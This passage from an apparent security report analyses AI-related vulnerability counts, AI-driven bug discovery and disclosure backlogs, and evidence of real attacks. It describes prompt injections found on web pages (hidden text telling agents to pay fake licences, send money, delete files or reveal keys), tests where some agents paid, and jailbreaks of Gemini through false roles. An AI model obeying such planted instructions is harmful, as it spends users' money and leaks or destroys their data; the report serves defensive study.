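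The overall number of CVEs is growing partly because more organisations can now assign them, so flaws that used to go unrecorded get an entry, as Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security pointed out at the CVE Program's forum in July 2026. Gamblin objected to describing the growth with words like "apocalypse", because the catalogue exists to name flaws, not to measure danger. A colleague, Ben Edwards, looked for signs that AI was speeding up publication by individual organisations. Edwards found some recent growth but warned against reading too much into it, since people still have to review each finding before it becomes a CVE.

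For AI products, a few vendors' decisions could change the total number of recorded vulnerabilities. If Anthropic freely uses its new authority to assign CVEs, the number recorded in its products will rise even if the products stay the same.

### Old kinds of flaw in new software

Most catalogued AI flaws are types that programmers knew about long before language models. About two-thirds of the AI-related CVEs in Maugeri's study were conventional flaws in supporting software, and one-third were attacks on the AI itself. In Trend Micro's data, the most common type is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in another visitor's browser. Code injection and the unsafe loading of data that can contain hidden commands come next. The latter is a particular risk for programs that open model files from strangers. This ranking is tentative because only 664 of the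 6,086 entries include a type.

Other counts support it, however. Wallarm found no entirely new class of vulnerability from AI in its data, only more chances for familiar ones. Even in Jordan's narrow list for 2025, only three of the 13 flaws were prompt injections. Kaspersky lists the main problems as weak access control, faulty authentication and various injections, although flaws of unknown type have outnumbered every other category in each quarter since the start of 2025.

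This is fairly good news for vendors, because they know how to fix a missing permission check. It also means a rising count is weak evidence that models themselves are becoming easier to fool.

The catalogue is an even poorer guide to prompt injection, because so many cases never enter it. The CVE rules require a security impact, and Piao and colleagues found that vendors declared issues related to AI features out of scope more often than any other kind. Bug bounties record more cases, but with broader definitions. System prompt leakage, where a model reveals its developer's hidden instructions (up 557% in two years), and misinformation (up 455%) were among the fastest-growing types of AI report in HackerOne's 2026 edition. Few of these reports are likely to qualify for a CVE.

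Trend Micro's total can therefore be too high, because it includes graphics drivers that many people wouldn't call AI, and too low, because it misses many of the injections that affect AI assistants.

### The missing measure of use

Measuring whether AI products are becoming less secure requires dividing the number of flaws by how much people use the products and adjusting for how hard researchers searched. None of these counts makes either adjustment. Vendors of hosted assistants know how many people use them and could publish flaws per million users. For self-hosted software, the number of installations would be a reasonable substitute, though it is harder to measure.

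Girnus and colleagues surveyed 19,000 open-source MCP projects and estimated that between 4% and 20% contained exploitable flaws. That is between 760 and 3,800 projects, compared with the 95 MCP flaws they found in the catalogue for 2025, so the catalogue probably contains only a small fraction of what exists. But the range is wide, and many of the projects may have hardly any users. The survey also covers only one period. Repeating it each year with the same method would show whether new projects were getting safer.

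Another rate comes from Cobalt, a security firm that companies hire to test their systems by attacking them. Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* (2026) reports that about one in three of the flaws Cobalt finds in AI systems is high-risk, compared with about one in eight elsewhere, and that the gap has held for two years. More products or more tests wouldn't by themselves change this rate. But it measures how serious the flaws are, not how common they are. If Cobalt found 30 flaws in a product one year and three the next, a third could be high-risk both times.

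Knowing when each flaw entered the code would also help. Ozment and Schechter traced this for OpenBSD, and researchers could do the same for an open-source project such as TensorFlow or OpenClaw. If most newly reported flaws were years old, better searching would be the likely cause of the rise, but if most came from recent changes, developers would be adding flaws faster. Nobody seems to have published such a study of a large AI project.

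The most direct test would hold effort constant. For example, equally skilled testers could spend the same number of hours each year on the same 50 AI products, using the same tools. If they found fewer flaws each year, those products would probably be getting safer, even if the number of AI entries in the catalogue kept rising.

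## How automated bug finding changed discovery and repair

Efforts to find flaws rose sharply in 2026 because AI systems could do most of the work of finding them. The number of published flaws across all software, including AI products, more than doubled. Vendors fixed some groups of reported flaws as quickly as before, while thousands of other reports waited.

### How an AI system finds a flaw

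Developers have long used fuzzers, programs that feed malformed input to other software and record what makes it crash. These tools raise many false alarms, so people still had to check each result, prove which ones were security flaws and write the fixes.

An AI agent can do these later steps too. It reads a program's code, forms a theory about where the program might fail, tests the theory, and writes a report with a working attack as proof. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as working this way with little human help. Anthropic gave the model to selected companies in April 2026.

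In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. Lbath and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which GLM 5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. Restricting access to Mythos Preview therefore delayed the spread of the ability to produce such attacks by only about four months.

### More flaws in every kind of software

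Lbath and colleagues analysed more than 300,000 CVE records published since 2018. There were 89,749 new records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The increase covered every type of flaw, but six of the organisations that issue CVEs, including Microsoft, Oracle and GitHub, accounted for two-thirds of it.

*Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, shows that the number of flaws published each month rose from 4,275 in January to 17,004 in October. The total for the year had reached about 101,000 by 21 November. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the monthly total rose fourfold, and the number of high and critical flaws rose almost fivefold. Epoch AI cautions that its dates are publication dates, not discovery dates. Reporting habits also affect the counts. For example, the developers of the Linux kernel began issuing their own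 CVEs in February 2024 and soon catalogued thousands of bug fixes.

Forecasters didn't expect such a large rise. In February, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, predicted a median of 59,427 CVEs for 2026, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). FIRST later raised its forecast to about 66,000. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, attributed the early excess almost entirely to two organisations that had greatly increased their output, rather than to less secure software.

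Gamblin put that excess at 46% for the first four months, but measured it against a February figure of 43,757 rather than the published median of 59,427. Epoch AI counted 20,265 CVEs in those months, only about 2% more than a third of that median. The larger excess came later in the year. The total passed the revised forecast in September, and at November's pace it would end the year near 124,000, above the top of February's interval.

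It is hard to tell how much of the rise is due to AI. Lbath and colleagues found 2,290 records from the first ten months of 2026 that list an AI system as the finder, up from 268 in all of 2025. That is less than 3% of the year's records, but most records don't list any tool, so the true share is probably higher.

The indirect evidence is stronger. Records that vendors issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, compared with 1.6-fold for records from third parties such as bug bounty programmes. Vendors could always read their own code, so something must have made searching it much easier. People who had never before been credited with finding a flaw received 70% of the credits in 2026, which suggests that finding flaws now takes less experience.

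Serious flaws at least ten years old turned up 6 to 11 times as often per month in late 2026 as in 2025, an increase that worse programming in 2026 can't explain. Among records where the flaw's age is known, the share of these old flaws rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points, so newer flaws increased a great deal too. Outside the Linux kernel, the age is known for only 2% to 3% of records.

The rise in flaws counted across all software explains only part of the increase for AI products. Kaspersky's count of flaws in AI products rose tenfold between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while Epoch AI's total for all software rose by 60%.

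### A natural experiment with early access

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large US organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own and open-source software. IBM joined in May. Anthropic's terms already barred companies controlled from China, so Mosk could compare 13 organisations that had the model with 267 Chinese firms that could not get it.

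Mosk compared the change in the number of flaws published by Glasswing firms with the change at Chinese firms, over six months on either side of the April launch. Using changes rather than totals accounts for lasting differences between the groups, such as Glasswing firms publishing far more flaws than typical Chinese firms. Comparing the groups also accounts for other changes that spring that affected both. The method isolates the effect of access to the model if published flaws would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups.

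The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms'. A firm that had published 29 flaws a month published about 36 more. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, and the increase included flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks. The average number of flaws found by a firm's own staff rose from about four a month to 32, which is good evidence that the firms were finding flaws with the model and not just publishing outsiders' reports.

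The size of the effect is uncertain. When Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large companies outside China, the estimated increase was only about 40%. That comparison ends in May, before Anthropic gave the model to roughly 150 more organisations and before the summer, when the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose most. The Chinese firms are smaller and must follow stricter national rules on publishing flaws.

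Anthropic also picked firms whose software is widely used, rather than choosing at random, and these firms might have searched harder for flaws anyway. Mosk found no significant difference in trend before the firms had access, and no effect in a test that moved the launch date a year earlier. These checks make the result more believable, but they can't rule out another change at the same time. The data also include only published flaws, so they don't show how many the firms found or how many remain.

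The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell, relative to the Chinese firms, by about two-thirds of its earlier rate of 1.4%. The number of exploited flaws didn't change measurably, so the lower share doesn't show that attacks became rarer. Before the launch, the 13 firms published roughly 377 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.7%, within three months. If the firms publish twice as many and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 0.9%, although customers face as many exploited flaws as before.

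Mosk calls the decline suggestive. If the firms were finding flaws before attackers could use them, the number of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before anyone publishes them, should eventually fall. It hadn't fallen by the end of the study, perhaps because attackers had prepared many of those attacks before April. There was no sign that attackers rushed to exploit the extra flaws, which eases one worry about publication. But exploitation is so rare that the study could have missed a moderate change in either direction.

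Researchers outside the Glasswing firms didn't have the model and had to compete with it. After the launch, those who had worked only on these firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than before, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. They were active as often as before. An earlier drift may explain part of the decline, but the shift suggests that companies without the model got some extra scrutiny from researchers it had displaced.

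### A steady median and a growing queue

Lbath and colleagues measured repair times in 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to vendors and gives them 120 days to release a fix. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Google's Chrome team became somewhat faster. Its median for outside reports was 50 days in 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Mosk likewise found no sign that the Glasswing firms had slowed down.

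Attackers didn't speed up noticeably either. Among flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of the CVE record, the median time from record to listing stayed between two and five days each year from 2022 to 2026. In demonstrations, however, Mythos Preview wrote browser attacks within hours of seeing a published patch. Lbath and colleagues can't tell whether defenders have kept up or attackers haven't yet used such tools on a large scale.

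The repair times include only flaws that have been fixed, so they can hide a growing backlog. Suppose a project receives 20 reports a month and fixes each in about 100 days. Reports then rise to 100 a month, but the developers can fix only 25. If they pick the 25 most serious new reports each month and still take about 100 days over each, the median stays at about 100 days. The other 75 go unfixed, and after a year the backlog reaches 900. The median would rise if the developers took reports in the order they arrived, because each report would wait longer to be fixed.

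The Zero Day Initiative's figures may be especially steady because its deadline gives vendors a reason to deal with those reports first. None of the advisories in the sample credits an AI system, so they don't show how vendors handle reports from AI. The latest quarter had the highest median, 148 days, but this could be chance because it had only 28 cases.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that, as of May 2026, developers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious bugs that Mythos Preview had found and Anthropic had reported. Serious bugs found by the model took about two weeks to patch on average, and some developers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

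### Anthropic's unfixed reports

Anthropic also uses its models to search for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes totals of 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched as of 22 May. By 2 November, the totals had risen to 5,087 reported and 629 patched (Anthropic, 2026). Developers had patched 532 more flaws in just over five months, but the number of reported flaws still unpatched had nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

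A lower figure for fixes, 217, has received more attention. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to developers. Both numbers come from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that the dashboard's figure of 629 includes every fix that developers have released, and that only 217 of these are marked "fixed" in the ledger.

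The trend also depends on which figure is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 15 new fixes in the ledger between September and November. But Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had noted 421 patched flaws on the dashboard in September, which implies 208 new fixes over the same period. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells vulnerability data and has an interest in questioning a rival source. Still, even the dashboard's higher total leaves 88% of the reports unfixed, though many are recent, which partly excuses the low rate.

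An even larger queue has yet to reach the developers. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. Anthropic describes human review as the slowest step, and it hasn't had the capacity to report some of the flaws it has confirmed.

While a finding waits, somebody else may discover the same flaw. The number of findings marked as duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to about 1,670 in November, and Garrity found 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Lbath and colleagues describe a flaw in PHP, a language used to build websites, that three parties reported within six weeks. Attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. Linux developers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

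How reports reach developers seems to affect whether they get fixed. The table gives some of the programmes that Lbath and colleagues compared.

| Programme | How reports reach developers | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz (Google's fuzzing service) | Built into the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Big Sleep (Google's AI agent) | Selected reports | 87 | 94% |
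| syzbot (a fuzzer for the Linux kernel) | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Anthropic, reviewed by an outside firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

The syzbot figures are from 2019 to 2023, so developers were leaving most bulk reports unfixed before AI systems sent any. The programmes also differ in how serious their findings are and how long developers have had to fix them, so the reporting method can't explain the whole gap. But a company that scans its own code can assign staff to handle the results, while an outsider who scans a volunteer's project mostly creates work for the volunteer. According to Anthropic, Palo Alto Networks, a network security company and Glasswing partner, put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release.

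AI may also shorten the queue by writing fixes. Google's agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that only 0.53% of the fixes from its system for partners had to be withdrawn. Most such figures come from the companies that build the tools. In one benchmark, a language model working alone introduced new flaws with its patches. Even a good fix protects only the customers who install it. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organisations fully dealt with just 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025.

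### Invalid and exaggerated reports

The queue also contains reports of flaws that don't exist. A language model can write a convincing report about a harmless bug, or invent the flaw, and a developer has to read the code to check. In 2025 only about 5% of the reports sent to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, described real vulnerabilities. If each report takes two hours to check, developers spend about 40 hours checking reports for every real flaw they find. In January 2026 curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, announced the end of its bug bounty.

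Reports have since improved. By October 2026 Stenberg was describing a high volume of good ones, and 97% of the reports sent to wolfSSL, an encryption library, were valid, according to Lbath and colleagues. Many projects now struggle more with the number of reports than with their quality.

The quality of reports still varies when nobody checks them first. Anthropic sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to developers who had asked to receive everything. curl received 45 reports from Anthropic, 34 of which VulnCheck describes as published. Of those 34, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor vulnerabilities and nine still awaited a decision.

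This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure of 94.2% valid findings, because that figure covers only the 17% that outside firms had reviewed. It also counts as valid any flaws that someone had already reported or that developers don't intend to fix, so a "valid" finding may still be of no use to the person who receives it.

Claude's severity ratings can mislead developers about what to fix first. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the developers rated only 51.3% that way. According to KIberblick, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public since 26 October 2026. Curl's developers no longer have to handle these flaws in secret, but attackers may see them before a fix is ready.

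### What carries over to prompt injection

Ordinary flaws in AI products are easy to find, and a vendor can remove them with a code change. Prompt injections are also easy to find but much harder to repair. Lbath and colleagues define a correct patch as one that removes the root cause without breaking the software, and no code change does this for prompt injection in current language models.

Developers who find a memory error before an attacker does can remove it for good, but training a model to ignore one hostile email leaves the attacker other wordings to try. Early access to a better search tool would therefore help the model's vendor less than it helped the Glasswing firms.

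Prompt injections also take more effort to confirm than memory errors. A crash confirms a memory error at once, but an injection that works only some of the time needs many trials, and the vendor has to repeat them whenever it changes the model.

AI vendors also benefit from searching their own products for flaws, because they can train their models on the attacks they find. They can also group attacks by what they achieve. Suppose an automated attacker finds 1,000 emails that make an assistant forward private files. A vendor that treats each email as a separate flaw will do a lot of work for little improvement. If it instead requires users to approve each file before the assistant forwards it, that one change can stop all 1,000 attacks, as long as users read what they approve.

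## Evidence of real attacks on AI systems

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far. Criminals and governments attack AI systems too, but the evidence of their attacks varies in strength. A web search can find hostile text that no AI system may have read. A vendor can detect attempted attacks on its product, but those attempts may fail, so harm is certain only when investigators find a victim.

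Searches in 2026 found hostile text on the open web, much of it crude or meant as a joke, but none of the searches identified a victim. The best-documented harm came from attacks on the ordinary software around AI models.

### Prompt injections on the open web

In March and April 2026, three companies published the results of searches for prompt injections on web pages, but only Google said how many pages it had searched. It used Common Crawl, an archive that copies two to three billion pages of the English-language web each month. Most are static pages such as blogs and forums, and the archive leaves out most social media.

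Google first looked for phrases that are common in prompt injections. Most of the matches were harmless, because people who explain prompt injection use the same phrases. Google then used its Gemini model to judge whether each passage seemed out of place on its page, and people checked the results.

Many of the remaining injections were either pranks, such as hidden text that changes an assistant's tone, or marketing meant to make assistants recommend a business. Some site owners gave assistants harmless advice on summarising a page. Others tried to keep AI systems away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were attempts to steal data, and some were attempts to delete the user's files. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work and came mostly from people running experiments or playing pranks.

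Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gave no totals, so the number of additional injections may have been small. The malicious category also includes attempts to delete files, so pranks may account for some of the rise.

The other two searches came from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described 12 cases from its own monitoring data. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani at Forcepoint, described ten.

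| | Google | Unit 42 | Sewani (Forcepoint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | April 2026 | March 2026 | April 2026 |
| Pages searched | 2–3 billion per monthly snapshot | Not stated | Not stated |
| Results | Types of injection, without totals | 12 cases, plus shares by purpose | 10 cases |
| Prank, marketing or malice | Mostly pranks, marketing and experiments | 28.6% asked for irrelevant output, 14.2% for destruction of data, 6.2% for payments | About half would do real harm if an agent obeyed |
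| Confirmed victims | None | None | None |

Unit 42 has little information about which injections work, so it rates each one by the action it is meant to trigger. A one-line comment with an instruction for an AI to delete its database is therefore rated critical, even if no assistant would follow it. Most of the injections used simple persuasion, such as posing as a security update, and more than a third were not hidden.

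The clearest case of malice was a scam advertisement for military glasses, which Unit 42 reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 injections, hidden in different ways, that were meant to make an AI advertisement checker approve it. The scammer evidently put real work into the attack, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case where such an attack fooled a checker in actual use.

Five of Sewani's ten injections are instructions for an agent to reveal a key, open an administrator page, delete files, make a donation or send $5,000 through PayPal. The other five promote a website or its author, stop the assistant from answering, or change what it writes.

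Even the injections that look harmful are hard to interpret. The page that asks for a key also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual term for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle, so it may be part of a puzzle. Another injection is labelled "AI funnies" in the page's code. Sewani thinks the label is meant to make an attack look innocent, but it could be a joke. The lists also overlap, since Unit 42 had already reported the site that asks for $5,000.

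Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. However, Sewani suspects organised tools, because several sites appear to share the same templates.

### Signs of organised crime

The security company Zscaler later reported something closer to a campaign in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The attacker set up a fake documentation site for a Python package and filled it with keywords to attract search traffic. The attacker used hidden text to tell AI agents that they needed a $3 licence and to give them a payment link. Ten code repositories led to similar sites, one of which Unit 42 had reported in March.

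Zscaler tested the site on an agent with payment tools and no spending limit, running it with each of 26 models. The agent paid when it ran on four of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. There is no sign that any agent outside the test paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received only payments larger than the site's price, though card payments wouldn't appear there. The site also offered the licence to human visitors, so even a $3 payment could have come from a person.

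Zscaler also found a fake version of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text describing it to assistants as the official site. No model mistook the fake for the official site when it had the real one for comparison. Without the real site, two of the 26 models did so in at least one test.

Criminals have also started selling prompt injection tools. *Notes from Underground*, published by the security company Proofpoint in July 2026, describes advertisements on criminal forums for programs that hide instructions in emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Prices start at about $150 a month. Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and isn't sure an agent would act on the hidden text in one of the sample PDFs. It suspects most criminals see little reason to change their methods while tricking people still works so well.

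Articles such as *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) spread news of these tools in August. These articles rely on Proofpoint's research, so they aren't independent evidence.

The sellers of these tools seem to be following published research. Researchers had already suggested hiding white text on a white background, and Google had tested hostile calendar events in 2025. But nobody has traced any of the tools to a particular demonstration.

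### Attempts that vendors can see

The vendor of a hosted model can see how some attackers use it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how UNC2814, one of several hacking groups that Google links to China or North Korea, told Gemini to act as a security expert and then asked for help finding flaws in routers. Google also analysed PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android app that gives Gemini an innocent-sounding role to get past its safety filters, then uses the model's answers to operate the victim's phone.

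Both are jailbreaks and good evidence that real attackers use them. However, the attackers wanted to use the model as a tool against other people. Giving a model a false role is also a simple, familiar trick that requires no recent research.

Some groups use scripts to register accounts automatically, or pool many accounts, which makes bans less effective.

Criminals also disguise malware as add-ons for AI agents. In early 2026, researchers reported malicious "skills" for the OpenClaw assistant that ran hidden commands on the user's computer. OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, check every skill in its public marketplace.

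Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* reports that the security company ESET identified thousands of malicious AI tools in public repositories in the first half of 2026. These were real attempts to harm users, but the count doesn't show how many people installed one of the tools.

### How many catalogued flaws attackers use

Expel reviewed more than 1,250 AI-related CVEs from 50 vendors and reported evidence of exploitation for 4.2%. But besides real attacks, it counted researchers' demonstrations, vendors' advisories and EPSS scores, which forecast the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. For example, it included one flaw in Anthropic's coding agent because of a demonstration posted on GitHub and an EPSS score of 23%.

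The percentage is doubtful even by Expel's own definition. Expel looked closely at ten products, which had about 770 of the 1,250 CVEs, and listed 33 flaws with evidence of exploitation. That is about 4.3% of the 770 but only 2.6% of the 1,250. The list has exactly three flaws for each of nine products and six for Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, so it looks like a selection of the most worrying flaws rather than a full count.

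CISA's list of exploited flaws is a stricter measure, because CISA adds a flaw only when it has evidence that attackers have used it. By 19 August 2026, the list included 11 flaws that Expel considers AI-related. If all 11 are among Expel's 1,250, about 0.9% of Expel's flaws are known to have been exploited. This is a minimum, since CISA can't list a flaw if nobody has noticed attackers using it.

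CISA added ten of the 11 in 2026, which suggests that attackers are taking more interest in AI software, or that more people are watching for them. Six of the 11 are in Langflow and two are in LiteLLM, a program that connects software to AI models. All eight are ordinary software flaws, such as missing authentication and SQL injection. One of the other three is in Trivy, which scans software for flaws and isn't an AI product.

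### Langflow and LiteLLM

Langflow, which companies can run on their own servers, had a flaw (CVE-2026-33017) that let anyone who could reach such a server run code on it with a single request and no password. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Exploit Critical Langflow Bug in Just 20 Hours*, citing the security company Sysdig, reports that attackers were exploiting the flaw within 20 hours of its disclosure. Nobody had published a working demonstration, so the attackers must have developed their own from the description in the advisory. CISA added the flaw to its list on 25 March 2026.

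The dates for the other five Langflow flaws don't show whether attackers had a demonstration to copy. One has a 2025 identifier, but CISA didn't add it to its list until May 2026. Attackers may have been slow to use it, or they may have used it earlier without anyone noticing.

LiteLLM gives a program one connection to many companies' models, so it often handles the keys to all of them. In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP planted credential-stealing code in LiteLLM. The compromised software was reportedly online for about three hours and had some 47,000 downloads. The download count doesn't measure the number of victims, because automated systems may download the same package many times.

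TeamPCP used ordinary supply-chain methods, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people install. Google Threat Intelligence Group says TeamPCP gained access through compromised packages and malicious code contributions, in a campaign that also affected Trivy and the security company Checkmarx. The attackers then worked with ransomware and extortion gangs to make money from the stolen credentials.

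Google's incident response company, Mandiant, handled numerous incidents connected with the campaign. This is the strongest evidence of harm to victims in any of these cases, although Google doesn't say how many of the victims were attacked through LiteLLM. The two LiteLLM flaws on CISA's list are separate from this campaign, because TeamPCP planted its own code in LiteLLM instead of exploiting an existing flaw.

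| Case | Strongest evidence | Where the method came from |
|---|---|---|
| Scam advertisement | Hostile text on a web page | No particular demonstration identified |
| Fake Python documentation | Hostile text that worked on 4 of 26 models in a test | No particular demonstration identified |
| Jailbreaks of Gemini | Attempts seen by the vendor | Simple, familiar trick |
| OpenClaw skills | Malicious add-ons in circulation | Ordinary disguised malware |
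| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | Confirmed exploitation | The advisory, with no public demonstration |
| LiteLLM package | Confirmed victims of the wider campaign | Ordinary supply-chain attack |

In early 2026, Google had not seen attackers make a breakthrough against the core security of leading models. Attackers may not have needed one, because they could steal access keys with older methods.

### Whether publication helps attackers

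The Langflow case supports the concern that publishing flaws helps attackers. Attackers learned where to look from the advisory and were ready within a day, before many companies could have tested and installed an update. AI also helps attackers use published material on a larger scale. Google saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of prompts to analyse published flaws and check whether demonstration attacks worked.

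But keeping quiet about Langflow would have left its users with a dangerous flaw and no reason to update. Attackers might also have found the flaw themselves. TeamPCP didn't need a published AI attack, and neither did the criminals Google caught preparing a mass attack with an unpublished flaw in a popular administration tool. They had probably found that flaw using AI. Google told the vendor and may have stopped the attack.

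There is little evidence so far that publishing prompt injection research has helped attackers much. Google searched the web and found few advanced attempts to steal data, even though researchers had published suitable prompts in 2025. This is only weakly reassuring, because most of the published attacks used emails or documents that a web search can't reach. The tools Proofpoint found also suggest that criminals may copy research after a delay. Google expects more and better attacks, since agents can now do more and are therefore more valuable targets.

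Expel's 4.2% figure can't help settle the dispute because Expel counts a published demonstration as evidence of exploitation. Publishing an attack can therefore raise the figure even if no criminal ever uses that attack.

The dispute matters most for self-hosted software such as Langflow, whose users have to install the fix themselves. Leaving out the demonstration code didn't protect them for even a day. For a flaw that simple, how quickly users install the fix probably matters more than how much detail the advisory gives.

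### What detection misses

A successful prompt injection may look like normal use. The agent reads an email, searches some files and opens a link, all with permissions the user gave it. If the product is hosted, the vendor holds the logs that could reveal what happened. Outsiders therefore can't check Microsoft's statement that EchoLeak affected no customers.

The web searches probably also missed the most sophisticated attacks. Someone who wants a particular company's data is more likely to send an email or share a document than to post text on a public website. Searching for well-known phrases also favours crude attacks and would miss text written like an ordinary message, such as the EchoLeak email. The injections found on the web may therefore look unsophisticated partly because crude attacks are the easiest to find.

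CISA's list has a different bias, toward software that customers can run themselves, where security companies can watch for attacks. All 11 of the AI-related flaws on the list are in software of this kind. A flaw in a hosted assistant may have no CVE, and without one it can't be listed even if criminals have used it. The absence of hosted assistants from the list is therefore poor evidence that they are safe.

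Vendors could fill some of this gap by publishing how many successful injections they find in their logs each year. They would also have to explain how they searched, because a vendor that barely looked could truthfully report none.

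## How researchers and security companies inform buyers

A company choosing an AI assistant can rarely have a skilled attacker test it first, and only the vendor can read the logs of a hosted product. Most buyers therefore depend on what others tell them, such as a rule of thumb, a ranked list, a conference demonstration or a percentage on a security company's website. These reach far more people than the research behind them, but leave out some of its detail.

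### From a list of leaks to a rule

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, listed 17 examples of AI products and features that researchers had tricked into leaking data since April 2023, including ChatGPT and the workplace chat service Slack. Willison argued that an agent becomes dangerous when it has three abilities at once: it can see private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it can send information out. An attacker needs the first to have something to steal, the second to reach the model, and the third to get the data out.

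Vendors had promptly fixed almost all of these leaks, usually by blocking the route by which data left. But users can also create the combination themselves by connecting tools from different makers, and then no single vendor can fix it. Willison wrote for these users and told them to avoid the combination altogether. In Willison's view, filters were no substitute because a product that catches 95% of attacks still fails by the standards of web security.

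Willison had also coined the term "prompt injection", but many developers confused it with jailbreaking and ignored it as somebody else's problem. The new phrase describes what an agent can do, so a buyer can check a product against it without understanding how the attack works.

In October 2025, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

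- A: it processes text from untrusted sources.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three properties, a person must approve what the agent does, or the developer must find another reliable check. Meta credits Willison's trifecta as an inspiration. Willison was concerned with stolen data, but Meta's third property also covers agents that can delete a file or make a payment.

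### The rule applied to an inbox

Meta's example is an email assistant much like the one that leaked a worker's tax documents. The rule forbids an assistant that reads strangers' emails, searches the whole inbox and sends messages without supervision, so a designer has to give up or restrict one of the three.

| Property restricted | What the assistant can still do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
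| A: untrusted text | Search the inbox and send replies, but read new mail only from trusted senders | A trusted colleague forwards a hostile email, or a criminal takes over the colleague's account |
| B: private data | Read strangers' mail and reply to it, from an account with nothing sensitive in it | A hostile email makes the assistant send spam |
| C: outside actions | Read and search everything, but email only trusted recipients or send only what the user approves | The summary is false, or the user approves a message without reading it |

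The second option is impractical for a real email assistant, because inboxes are full of private data. Meta suggests it for a test environment. In practice, the choice is between an assistant that ignores mail from strangers and one that asks permission, and most people want help with mail from strangers.

A designer can also miscount the properties a product has. Microsoft's Copilot leaves sending emails to the user, so it might seem to lack property C, but the EchoLeak attack got data out through an image. The rule works only if the designer finds every route by which data can leave, and several vendors in the earlier cases had missed one.

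Counting by session creates another gap. Meta allows an agent to browse the web and then read private files if it permanently loses the ability to communicate before opening them. That is sensible if sessions are separate, but ZombieAgent planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, which could carry an attacker's text into a later session that seemed to contain none.

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) records that Meta's original diagram labelled any combination of two properties "Safe". In a comment on *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that an agent which reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even with no private data to steal. Meta's team accepted the objection and revised the diagram, explaining that the rule was a minimum and didn't make an agent secure. Meta also says the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or less serious results of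 an injection, such as a misleading answer.

Evoke Security (2025), a start-up that works on securing agents, criticised the approval step for shifting the burden to the user, "which we know fails". Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning blindly. A company that buys an assistant with an approval step should therefore ask how often it will request approval, since an employee who sees two requests a day may well read them.

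### What happens when OWASP passes it on

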